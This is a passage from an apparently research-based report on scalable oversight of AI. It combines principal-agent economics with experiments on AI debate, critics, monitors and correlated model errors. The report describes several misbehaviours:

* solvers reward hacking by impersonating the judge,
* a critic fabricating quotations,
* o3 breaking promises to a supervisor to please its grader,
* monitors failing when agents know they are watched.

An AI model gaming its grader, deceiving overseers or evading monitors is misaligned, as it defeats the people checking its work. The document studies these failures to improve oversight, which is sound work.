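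The estimator's guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol is designed to reject a sound argument rather than accept a false one. The prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, even if all the others are unstable. In code review, the prover could supply enough overlapping tests to make the program credible even if the reviewer doubts each test.

It isn't clear how many important questions have such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. Long experience may justify an expert's 90 percent confidence even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check.

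An earlier version of the main theorem was also wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision, which uses the overall probability of each smaller claim instead.

### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were skeptical. They answered before and after three rounds with AI advisers. In debates, one copy of the language model GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. The comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned, and that side was right about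 half the time.

Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, moving from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage was clearest for judges with mainstream beliefs, who finished at 71.1 percent after debates and 56 percent after consultancies. Skeptical judges finished at 69.0 percent after debates and 64.3 percent after consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

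Consultants often changed judges' minds, both toward the right answer and away from it, which the average for consultancy obscures. Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded judges who had started with the wrong one 75 percent of the time, while consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who had started with the right one about half the time. Judges favored the truth somewhat even without a second adviser to defend it, but a judge who hears only one confident adviser is at serious risk of being misled if that adviser is wrong.

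*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers had about half of the judges in each experiment start with a false belief about the topic. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows accuracy before and after the judges heard from the advisers, including AI judges who were assigned no beliefs.

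| Study and judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | – |

People's accuracy rose by 16 points after the debate in Carro and colleagues' study, but they had started below the 50 percent expected by chance and were still wrong more than four times in ten. Another group watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

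Pooling the judges' answers helped more. In group votes that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

A debater can also appeal to the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits and gave debaters rhetorical tricks borrowed from competitive debating. These included *anchoring*, which plants an early impression that later evidence may not shift, and arguing at length. The human judges were susceptible to this kind of manipulation.

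### Was the single adviser a fair comparison?

Consultancy is a harsh baseline because researchers make the consultant defend a falsehood half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, whichever side the consultants had to defend, and so became less accurate. A talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a study in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time.

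In response, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. Debate was still the only method it tested in which stronger advisers led to significantly better judgments. Training the debaters improved judgments by about 4 percent.

In *open consultancy*, which is closer to how people use AI systems, the adviser chooses its own answer and argues for it, so a competent adviser is usually right. Comparing debate with open consultancy therefore measures what a second system adds to honest but fallible advice. When debate is compared with ordinary consultancy, the result also includes how much debate protects the judge from an adviser that has to lie.

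### A missing text or a missing skill

Debate has helped most consistently when the judge can't see some decisive evidence. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge picked the honest system's digit 88.9 percent of the time. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the figure fell to 74.4 percent.

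Later experiments used questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve people's answers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who answered more accurately with debates between skilled human debaters than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debates between AI systems also helped judges who couldn't see the story, and that human judges did better than AI ones.

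In these experiments, each debater could quote the passage that the other left out, much as the salesman and the assessor each documented the facts that favored them. That is useful, but it doesn't show that debate can help someone who has all the evidence but can't understand it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that when Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the full text in 2024, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. It also describes mostly negative results from debates about code before judges who couldn't program.

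Carro and colleagues think the same distinction explains their AI judges' results. These judges probably already knew most of the relevant facts from their training, so the debaters could do little except confuse them. People didn't know the facts, so they had more to learn.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed test of judges who lack ability. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

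The table shows the gain in *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
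| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these rows, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

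Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. On the programming problems, judges who had a second consultant instead of a critic still did worse than judges in debates, because no one was looking for mistakes.

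Judges who struggle with an argument may also do better if the two systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that having the systems work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3 percent with the weakest judge, but did not beat it with stronger judges.

### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on competition-style mathematics problems. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. In some runs the judge saw only the solution. In others, a second copy of the model was trained alongside the first as a critic,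 and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called *reward hacking*. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the height of the peak, because someone who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

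The best accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic and 74.7 percent with one. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model on the correct answers instead, it reached 77.3 percent, so adding a critic produced about 45 percent of the improvement that training on the correct answers did.

The researchers also tested whether the reward for winning could overcome a different goal. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and it did so at first. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and eventually reached about the same accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction may be easier to override than an aim acquired in earlier training.

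The critic also had to be constrained, because in early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. The judge favored length. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply, which also helped in the cheap-talk models, restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without replies. The replies relied on capital letters and accusations, but they seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. The solver and the critic were copies of the same model, so neither faced a more capable opponent.

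## Can a weaker rival check a more capable delegate?

In most of the models so far, the rivals are equally well informed. But people often delegate because the subject is hard, and they may then be unable to find a rival who understands it as well as the delegate does. Suppose the assessor can no longer work out what a roof needs but can still tell whether a particular plan includes unnecessary work.

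### A rival who can only object

Such a rival can be useful under Gilligan and Krehbiel's *closed rule*. The roofer makes one proposal, the assessor comments on it, and the homeowner either accepts it unchanged or keeps the status quo, here a standard $5,000 job.

Suppose again that the two men's biases are $1,000 in opposite directions, and that the roof needs $7,000 of work. The roofer would like $8,000 and the assessor $6,000. The assessor would object to an $8,000 job because he prefers the standard one. The roofer therefore asks for $7,000, which the assessor likes exactly as much as the standard job. Battaglini and colleagues call such a proposal a "compromise bill".

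| Roof needs | What happens | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $4,000 | The roofer asks for what he wants, and the assessor prefers it to $5,000 | $1,000 too much |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | No change suits both men | $5,000 |
| $6,000 to $8,000 | The roofer compromises | Within $1,000 of the right amount |
| More than $8,000 | The roofer asks for what he wants, and the assessor prefers it to $5,000 | $1,000 too much |

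Adding up the squared errors gives an expected loss of

b²(1 − 4b) + 4b³/3,

or 0.0073 at b = 0.1 and 0.0187 at b = 0.2. That is always better than letting the roofer decide, which costs her b². It is also better than Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium with a free choice when b is above ⅛. At b = 0.1 she overspends by $600 on average, but the roofer's proposals tell her more than his advice would.

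Krishna and Morgan objected that the closed rule can never bring the loss to zero, as a free choice can when the experts' biases are opposed and moderate. When the experts lean the same way, they found, the closed rule gets more information out of them than a free choice does. (In the laboratory, principals with opposed advisers lost more on average under the closed rule than with a free choice, at both levels of bias.)

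The assessor needs to know very little. If the roofer proposes $9,000, the assessor only has to know whether the roof needs more than $8,000. But he does have to understand what the proposal would do, and so far the homeowner has understood it too.

### Fire alarms

A legislature often can't tell what an agency's proposal would do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of finding out. In *police-patrol* oversight, legislators investigate for themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In *fire-alarm* oversight, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain. Fire-alarm oversight takes less work from the legislature, but the people who complain have interests of their own.

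Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, worked out when a legislature should believe an alarm. Suppose a town measures factory smoke on a scale from 0 to 100. The level is now 60, and the council wants 40. An agency proposes a new rule. The council can't tell what level the rule would produce, but a factory owner, who wants 100, can. The owner says only that the rule would be "better" or "worse" for the council than the present one. "Better" is true if the new level would be between 20 and 60.

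If lying carries no penalty, the council has little reason to listen to the owner. But suppose the penalty for a proven lie is as bad for the owner as losing 50 points of smoke, and the chance of someone proving it is 1 in 10. The expected penalty is then 5 points. If the owner says "better", the council can rule out any level between 60 and 65, because so small an increase wouldn't be worth the risk of lying. If the owner says "worse", the council can rule out levels between 55 and 60. The owner can still gain from bigger lies, and stops lying only when the expected penalty reaches 40 points, the most that any lie could gain it.

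Besides a penalty for lying and a chance of verification, Lupia and McCubbins found two conditions that help the principal learn. One is that whoever raises the alarm probably wants the same outcome as the principal. The other is a costly action by someone who knows the facts. If drafting a rule costs the agency as much as a 10-point change in smoke is worth to it, the council can infer that the new level would be at least 10 points from the current 60, since a smaller change wouldn't have been worth proposing. Except in extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, the principal learns nothing.

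A second informant can verify what the first tells the council. This affects the first informant only if the council has some reason to believe the second, either because the second would be penalized heavily for lying or because everyone knows that the two informants want different outcomes.

A weak rival is most useful when liars are punished, because a large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Lupia and McCubbins calculate the expected penalty by multiplying the chance that someone catches a liar, the chance that punishment follows, and the size of the punishment. A rival that catches one lie in 20 can still keep the owner honest if the owner loses 800 points for each proven lie. A large company with a reputation to lose might face a penalty on that scale. But the penalty has to grow as the rival gets weaker, and eventually no fine would be large enough. Penalties also can't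 deter a lie that gains the liar more than anyone could later take back.

### Who should lose when nobody proves anything?

Suppose two parties disagree, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right. Neither can forge evidence. The stronger party can prove its case 90 percent of the time when it is right, and the weaker party only 40 percent of the time when it is right. In 200 disputes, the judge should expect the following.

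| | Stronger party is right | Weaker party is right |
|---|---|---|
| The party that is right proves it | 90 | 40 |
| Neither proves anything | 10 | 60 |

When both are silent, the weaker party is right in 60 cases out of 70 (86 percent). The judge should therefore put the *burden of proof* on the stronger party, so that it loses unless it proves its case. She will then be wrong in 10 disputes out of 200, or 5 percent. She would be wrong in 17.5 percent of disputes if she tossed a coin when both were silent, and in 30 percent if she put the burden on the weaker party.

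Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used the burden of proof to argue for hearing two interested parties instead of having the arbitrator investigate. The adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average. In the example, an arbitrator who could discover the truth 65 percent of the time, the average of the parties' 90 and 40 percent, would have to guess in the other 35 percent of disputes. Half of those guesses would be wrong, for an error rate of 17.5 percent.

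Two parties who could each prove a true case 65 percent of the time would leave the judge with the same 17.5 percent, so the whole advantage in this example comes from the parties being unequal. Shin's 1996 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last.

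The weaker party's evidence doesn't reduce the judge's errors here, because she already rules for that party when neither side proves its case. She would be wrong 5 percent of the time even if the weaker party could never prove anything. Its evidence becomes useful when it is unlikely to be right to begin with. Suppose the stronger party is right in 900 disputes out of 1,000. Neither side then proves its case in 150 disputes, and the stronger party is right in 90 of them and the weaker party in 60. The judge should therefore rule for the stronger party in all 150, and she will be wrong 60 times. Without the weaker party's evidence, she would be wrong at least 90 times.

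The same reasoning applies when the judge has to set an amount. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) examines how an arbitrator setting compensation should adjust to what the two parties are likely to know. In the roof example, suppose the salesman has photographs 90 percent of the time and the assessor 40 percent. When both are silent, the homeowner should order about $2,900 of work instead of $5,000, which reduces her expected loss from 0.0292 to 0.0168.

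The rule requires evidence that she can check and a fair estimate of how often each side could produce it. If the stronger party could prove only 20 percent of its true cases, putting the burden on it would make her wrong 40 percent of the time, against 30 percent if she put the burden on the weaker party. She could easily overestimate how often an AI system can prove its case, because it may be able to prove far less than it knows. For example, a system might be excellent at judging how long old timber will last but have no evidence to offer except its track record.

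### Choosing the critic

The principal may be able to choose who checks the delegate. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) studies a critic who is as ignorant as the principal. In the model, a lobbyist knows the facts and speaks only to a committee, which reports to the legislature. The committee knows only what the lobbyist tells it, and the legislature chooses the committee's bias.

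Suppose the roofer's bias is $3,500, so the homeowner can't believe anything he tells her directly. She asks the assessor to speak to him and report back. The assessor has no ladder, and he wants $1,000 less work than she does. In equilibrium, the roofer tells him "low" if the roof needs less than $1,000 of work and "high" otherwise. The assessor always passes on "low", but when he hears "high", he reports "low" one time in six. The homeowner orders $3,500 of work when she hears "low" and $5,500 when she hears "high".

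Because some of the "low" reports are really about bad roofs, she orders a fairly large job even then. That makes it bearable for the roofer to admit that a roof is good. At the dividing line he would like $4,500, which is halfway between the two orders. The assessor doesn't mind distorting the message, because after "high" he would like $4,500 too. (He need not toss a die. Ambrus and colleagues note that a little uncertainty about the committee's exact bias has the same effect.)

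The homeowner's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0758, a small improvement for such a delicate arrangement. Her best choice also depends on the size of the roofer's bias. If it is up to about $1,700, she should let someone who fully shares it decide, which amounts to delegating to the roofer. If it is between that and about $3,200, she should give the decision to someone whose bias lies between hers and the roofer's. An opposed critic is best only above that range, and even there he reduces her loss by at most about 13 percent. At $5,000, nobody can get any information out of the roofer.

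A critic can also affect how hard the delegate works. In *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022), a politician drafts a reform and an overseer reports on its quality. Suppose, similarly, that a contractor designs a repair for a homeowner. The repair is worth 1 to her if it works and 0 if it fails, and the tarpaulin she has now is worth 0.15. The contractor gains 1 if she approves his design. He can raise the probability e that the repair works by working harder, at a cost of ⅔e², one of the cost functions that Gerardi and colleagues use. An inspector can tell good designs from bad ones. He chooses how strict his tests will be without seeing how hard the contractor worked, and the homeowner knows how strict they are.

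| Inspector | Designs that work | Good designs he passes | Bad designs he passes | Homeowner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Wants her to reject | 69% | 92% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Wants her to approve | 13% | 100% | 83% | 0.15 |

The friendly inspector passes as many bad designs as he can without making her ignore him. The contractor can count on this, so he hardly tries, and she ends up no better off than with the tarpaulin. The hostile inspector fails a few good designs, so the contractor has to make his design good enough to survive unfair treatment. Gerardi and colleagues show that the principal always ranks the three inspectors in this order when the contractor makes some effort.

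Hostility is also risky, because there is always an equilibrium in which the contractor makes no effort and she approves nothing. If the tarpaulin were worth more than 0.25, this would be the only equilibrium with a hostile inspector. The inspectors in this model also judge quality perfectly, so it shows how a critic's motives affect the outcome but not what happens when he can't judge the work well.

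### Competence or loyalty

If the more capable adviser is also the more biased one, the principal might want to add a loyal but less capable adviser. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) found that adding the second adviser can stop the more capable one from telling the truth.

In the model, each person has only a little information. Suppose the homeowner and the roofer have each tested one random spot on the roof, and a spot is more likely to be rotten the more work the roof needs. The homeowner orders the average amount of work needed by roofs with those results. Changing one result from sound to rotten raises her order by $2,500 when there are two tests and by $2,000 when there are three.

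Suppose the roofer's bias is $1,100. If he has found a sound spot and is the only adviser, lying would add $2,500 to the order, which is $1,400 more than he wants. Honesty would leave him $1,100 short, so he tells the truth. If she also consults her brother, who has tested a third spot and has almost no bias, the roofer's lie would add only $2,000. That overshoots by $900, which is less than the $1,100 shortfall from honesty, so he lies. The more she knows from other sources, the less any one report changes her order, and the less an adviser overshoots by exaggerating.

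The brother's test was as reliable as the roofer's. If it were less reliable, the roofer would stay honest up to a somewhat higher bias, between $1,000 and $1,250. Beyond that limit she has to choose between them, and Park and Squintani found that she should choose the better-informed adviser as long as he would be honest on his own. As the capable adviser's bias grows, she should first dismiss the loyal one and then, if the bias grows further, dismiss the capable one and rehire the loyal one. They cite Barack Obama's decision to keep Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defense secretary, as a case of choosing competence over loyalty.

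In this model neither adviser can show that the other is lying. Park and Squintani acknowledge that the result may change if advisers care about a reputation for honesty, since the leader could then compare their reports. So a weaker adviser who only adds information may do harm in situations where one who can expose a lie would help.

### How large a gap can AI systems bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between two AI systems. They used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 9 percent of the points. For each of four games, they estimated how a model's skill at overseeing, and at escaping oversight, varies with its general ability. Each skill stays flat while a model is too weak to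 play, then rises, and levels off once the model has mastered the task.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first trusted one.

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
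| Backdoor Code, which involves a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

Oversight succeeded far more often in Debate than in the other games, but it still failed almost half the time, and it fails more often against stronger systems. These rates come from curves fitted to particular games, so they are not forecasts for any real system. But they suggest that the kind of contest can matter as much as the size of the capability gap.

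Simple Elo arithmetic shows that a chain of weak checkers helps only if finding a fault is much easier than hiding one. If checking were an ordinary game with no advantage for either side, splitting a gap of 400 points into two steps of 200 would lower the checker's overall chance from 9 to 6 percent, because the checker would have a 24 percent chance at each step and would have to succeed twice. If the checker's task were easier by the equivalent of 800 points, the same split would raise the chance from 91 to 94 percent.

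Other work also suggests that effective monitoring depends on more than raw ability. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, had language models look for covert misbehavior in records of AI agents' actions. Changing how a weaker model worked through a long record could let it reliably monitor a stronger agent. But monitors became much less reliable when the agent knew it was being watched.

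### When a program can do the checking

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

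The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody needed a rival as capable as Claude to look for mistakes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein reported that separate computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted five days later (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

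A checker of this kind is much less capable than the system that wrote the proof. It can't come up with ideas about prime numbers or suggest a better argument. It only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because it tests every step, an obfuscated argument can't get a flawed one past it. The burden of proof is entirely on the stronger party, since a proof that doesn't pass is rejected, however capable its author.

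People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. Both tasks take far less work than reading the proof. For software, confirming that the specification captures what the manager wants can be much harder. A program can verify that code meets a written specification, but if the specification omits something the manager cares about, faulty code will pass.

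Many of the decisions in this report have no such specification. A program could check the arithmetic in the roofer's estimate and compare the materials with the building code, but it couldn't use fixed rules to determine how long the old timber will last, whether a stricter smoke limit is worth the lost jobs, or whether a patient would accept a drug's side effects. For those questions, the principal still needs someone who can judge the delegate's answer and has a reason to say when it is wrong.

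## What if the rivals share a bias or collude?

Suppose the roofer recommends $2,000 of unnecessary work and the assessor, who could have spotted it, doesn't object. The assessor may want the bigger job too, perhaps because he owns shares in the company that makes the tiles. He may have made the same mistake as the roofer because both learned from a manual that treats harmless lichen as a sign of rot. Or the roofer may have paid him to keep quiet. The homeowner hears no objection in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A reward for objecting might outbid a bribe, but it won't correct an assessor who mistakes lichen for rot.

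### A bias in common

Competition protects the user in Collina and colleagues' model because the rivals' biases cancel. To see what happens when part of the bias doesn't cancel, write each system's aim as

Uᵢ = u + s + dᵢ,

where u is the user's own aim, s is a bias that every system shares, and dᵢ is peculiar to system i. If the weights make the differences cancel, the weighted average of the systems' aims is u + s. Adding more systems doesn't remove s, because every one of them has it.

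If s is the same for every decision, it does no harm, since it favors none of them. The harm depends on how much s varies between decisions. Suppose the user's payoffs run from 0 to 1 and s runs from 0 to 0.3. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.15, leaves an error ε of up to 0.15 in either direction. The theorem limits the user's loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to 2ε, so competition could leave her up to 0.3 worse off.

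In the drug example, each maker wanted its own drug prescribed, and those stakes canceled out. But suppose both also gain 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes some drug instead of none. If a patient would be 0.4 better off without drugs, the makers' average payoff is higher when the doctor prescribes nothing, so at least one of them gains if she learns the truth. If the patient would be only 0.2 better off, their average payoff is higher when the doctor prescribes a drug, and the theorem no longer guarantees that either maker will tell her the truth. Competition here still corrects errors larger than the shared bias, but it may not correct smaller ones.

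Systems may also be biased in the same direction but to different degrees. Any weighted average of their aims is then at least as biased as the least biased system. This resembles Krishna and Morgan's finding that adding a second adviser who leans the same way can't improve on consulting the less biased one alone.

### Trained to please the grader

AI systems could acquire a common bias because companies train them in similar ways. In *reinforcement learning*, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and its behavior will look the same either way until the two conflict.

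Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

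| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader changed its behavior by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points later. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Its preferences changed much less during training when the documents put two other authorities in conflict.

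This tendency becomes a shared bias only if different companies' graders reward the same things. Suppose the graders at two companies give more credit for a finished task than for an honest report of failure. If a manager asks one company's system whether the code is ready and asks the other's to check, the manager may get a "yes" from both. But if the second system believes its grader rewards finding faults, the same tendency gives it a reason to look for them.

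Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait spread during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, if 1,000 rounds of training are spread over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in about 10 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model, even very rare reward-seeking can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

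Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported that Højmark and colleagues' result did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That evidence comes from a single course project.

### The same mistakes

Two systems can both be aligned with the user's interests and still be poor checks on each other if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models,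 with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for the greater agreement expected between accurate models. They also found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41).

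Shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With ρ at 0, nine judges are worth nine. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which made them worth only 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

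In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasting errors, which typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The last figure in the table below comes from applying the formula to that paper's three models.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges they are worth |
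|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Hard questions explain only part of this. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges' majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation. (Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and deliberately included many questions that divided them.)

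Using models from different companies may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40). They don't know why. They tested whether one common form of reinforcement learning could be responsible, but it slightly reduced the correlation among the small models they trained.

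Unlike a voter, a critic only has to notice the delegate's mistakes. Suppose a delegate answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 80 wrong, about the error rate of the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study. If a critic simply answers the same questions and objects whenever it disagrees, the study's average correlations imply roughly the following.

| Critic | Wrong answers it disputes, out of 80 | Right answers it disputes, out of 920 |
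|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the delegate, with independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| As accurate as the delegate, with a correlation of 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The small model disputes more of the delegate's mistakes than the equally capable critic does, because its mistakes are different from the delegate's. But seven out of eight of its objections are wrong, so it would be useful only if someone could check objections with little effort. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, to find out how accurate they are and which mistakes they share.

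These figures could make critics look worse than they are, because a system asked to look for mistakes may catch one it would have made itself. In the debate experiments, the critics that helped weaker judges were often copies of the system they criticized.

### Outbidding a bribe

An assessor who has found the unnecessary work and would otherwise report it may still accept money to keep quiet. Tirole (1986) modeled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, using a principal, a delegate and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence against the delegate. The supervisor can hide the evidence but can't forge it.

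If the unnecessary work is worth $2,000 to the roofer, he will pay the assessor up to $2,000 to hide the photograph that exposes it. The homeowner must therefore offer the assessor at least $2,000 for the photograph, which uses up all the money she saves by seeing it. She can recover the cost by reducing the assessor's fixed fee. If he finds such a photograph on one roof in ten, the reward costs her $200 per inspection on average, and she can pay him $200 less for each visit.

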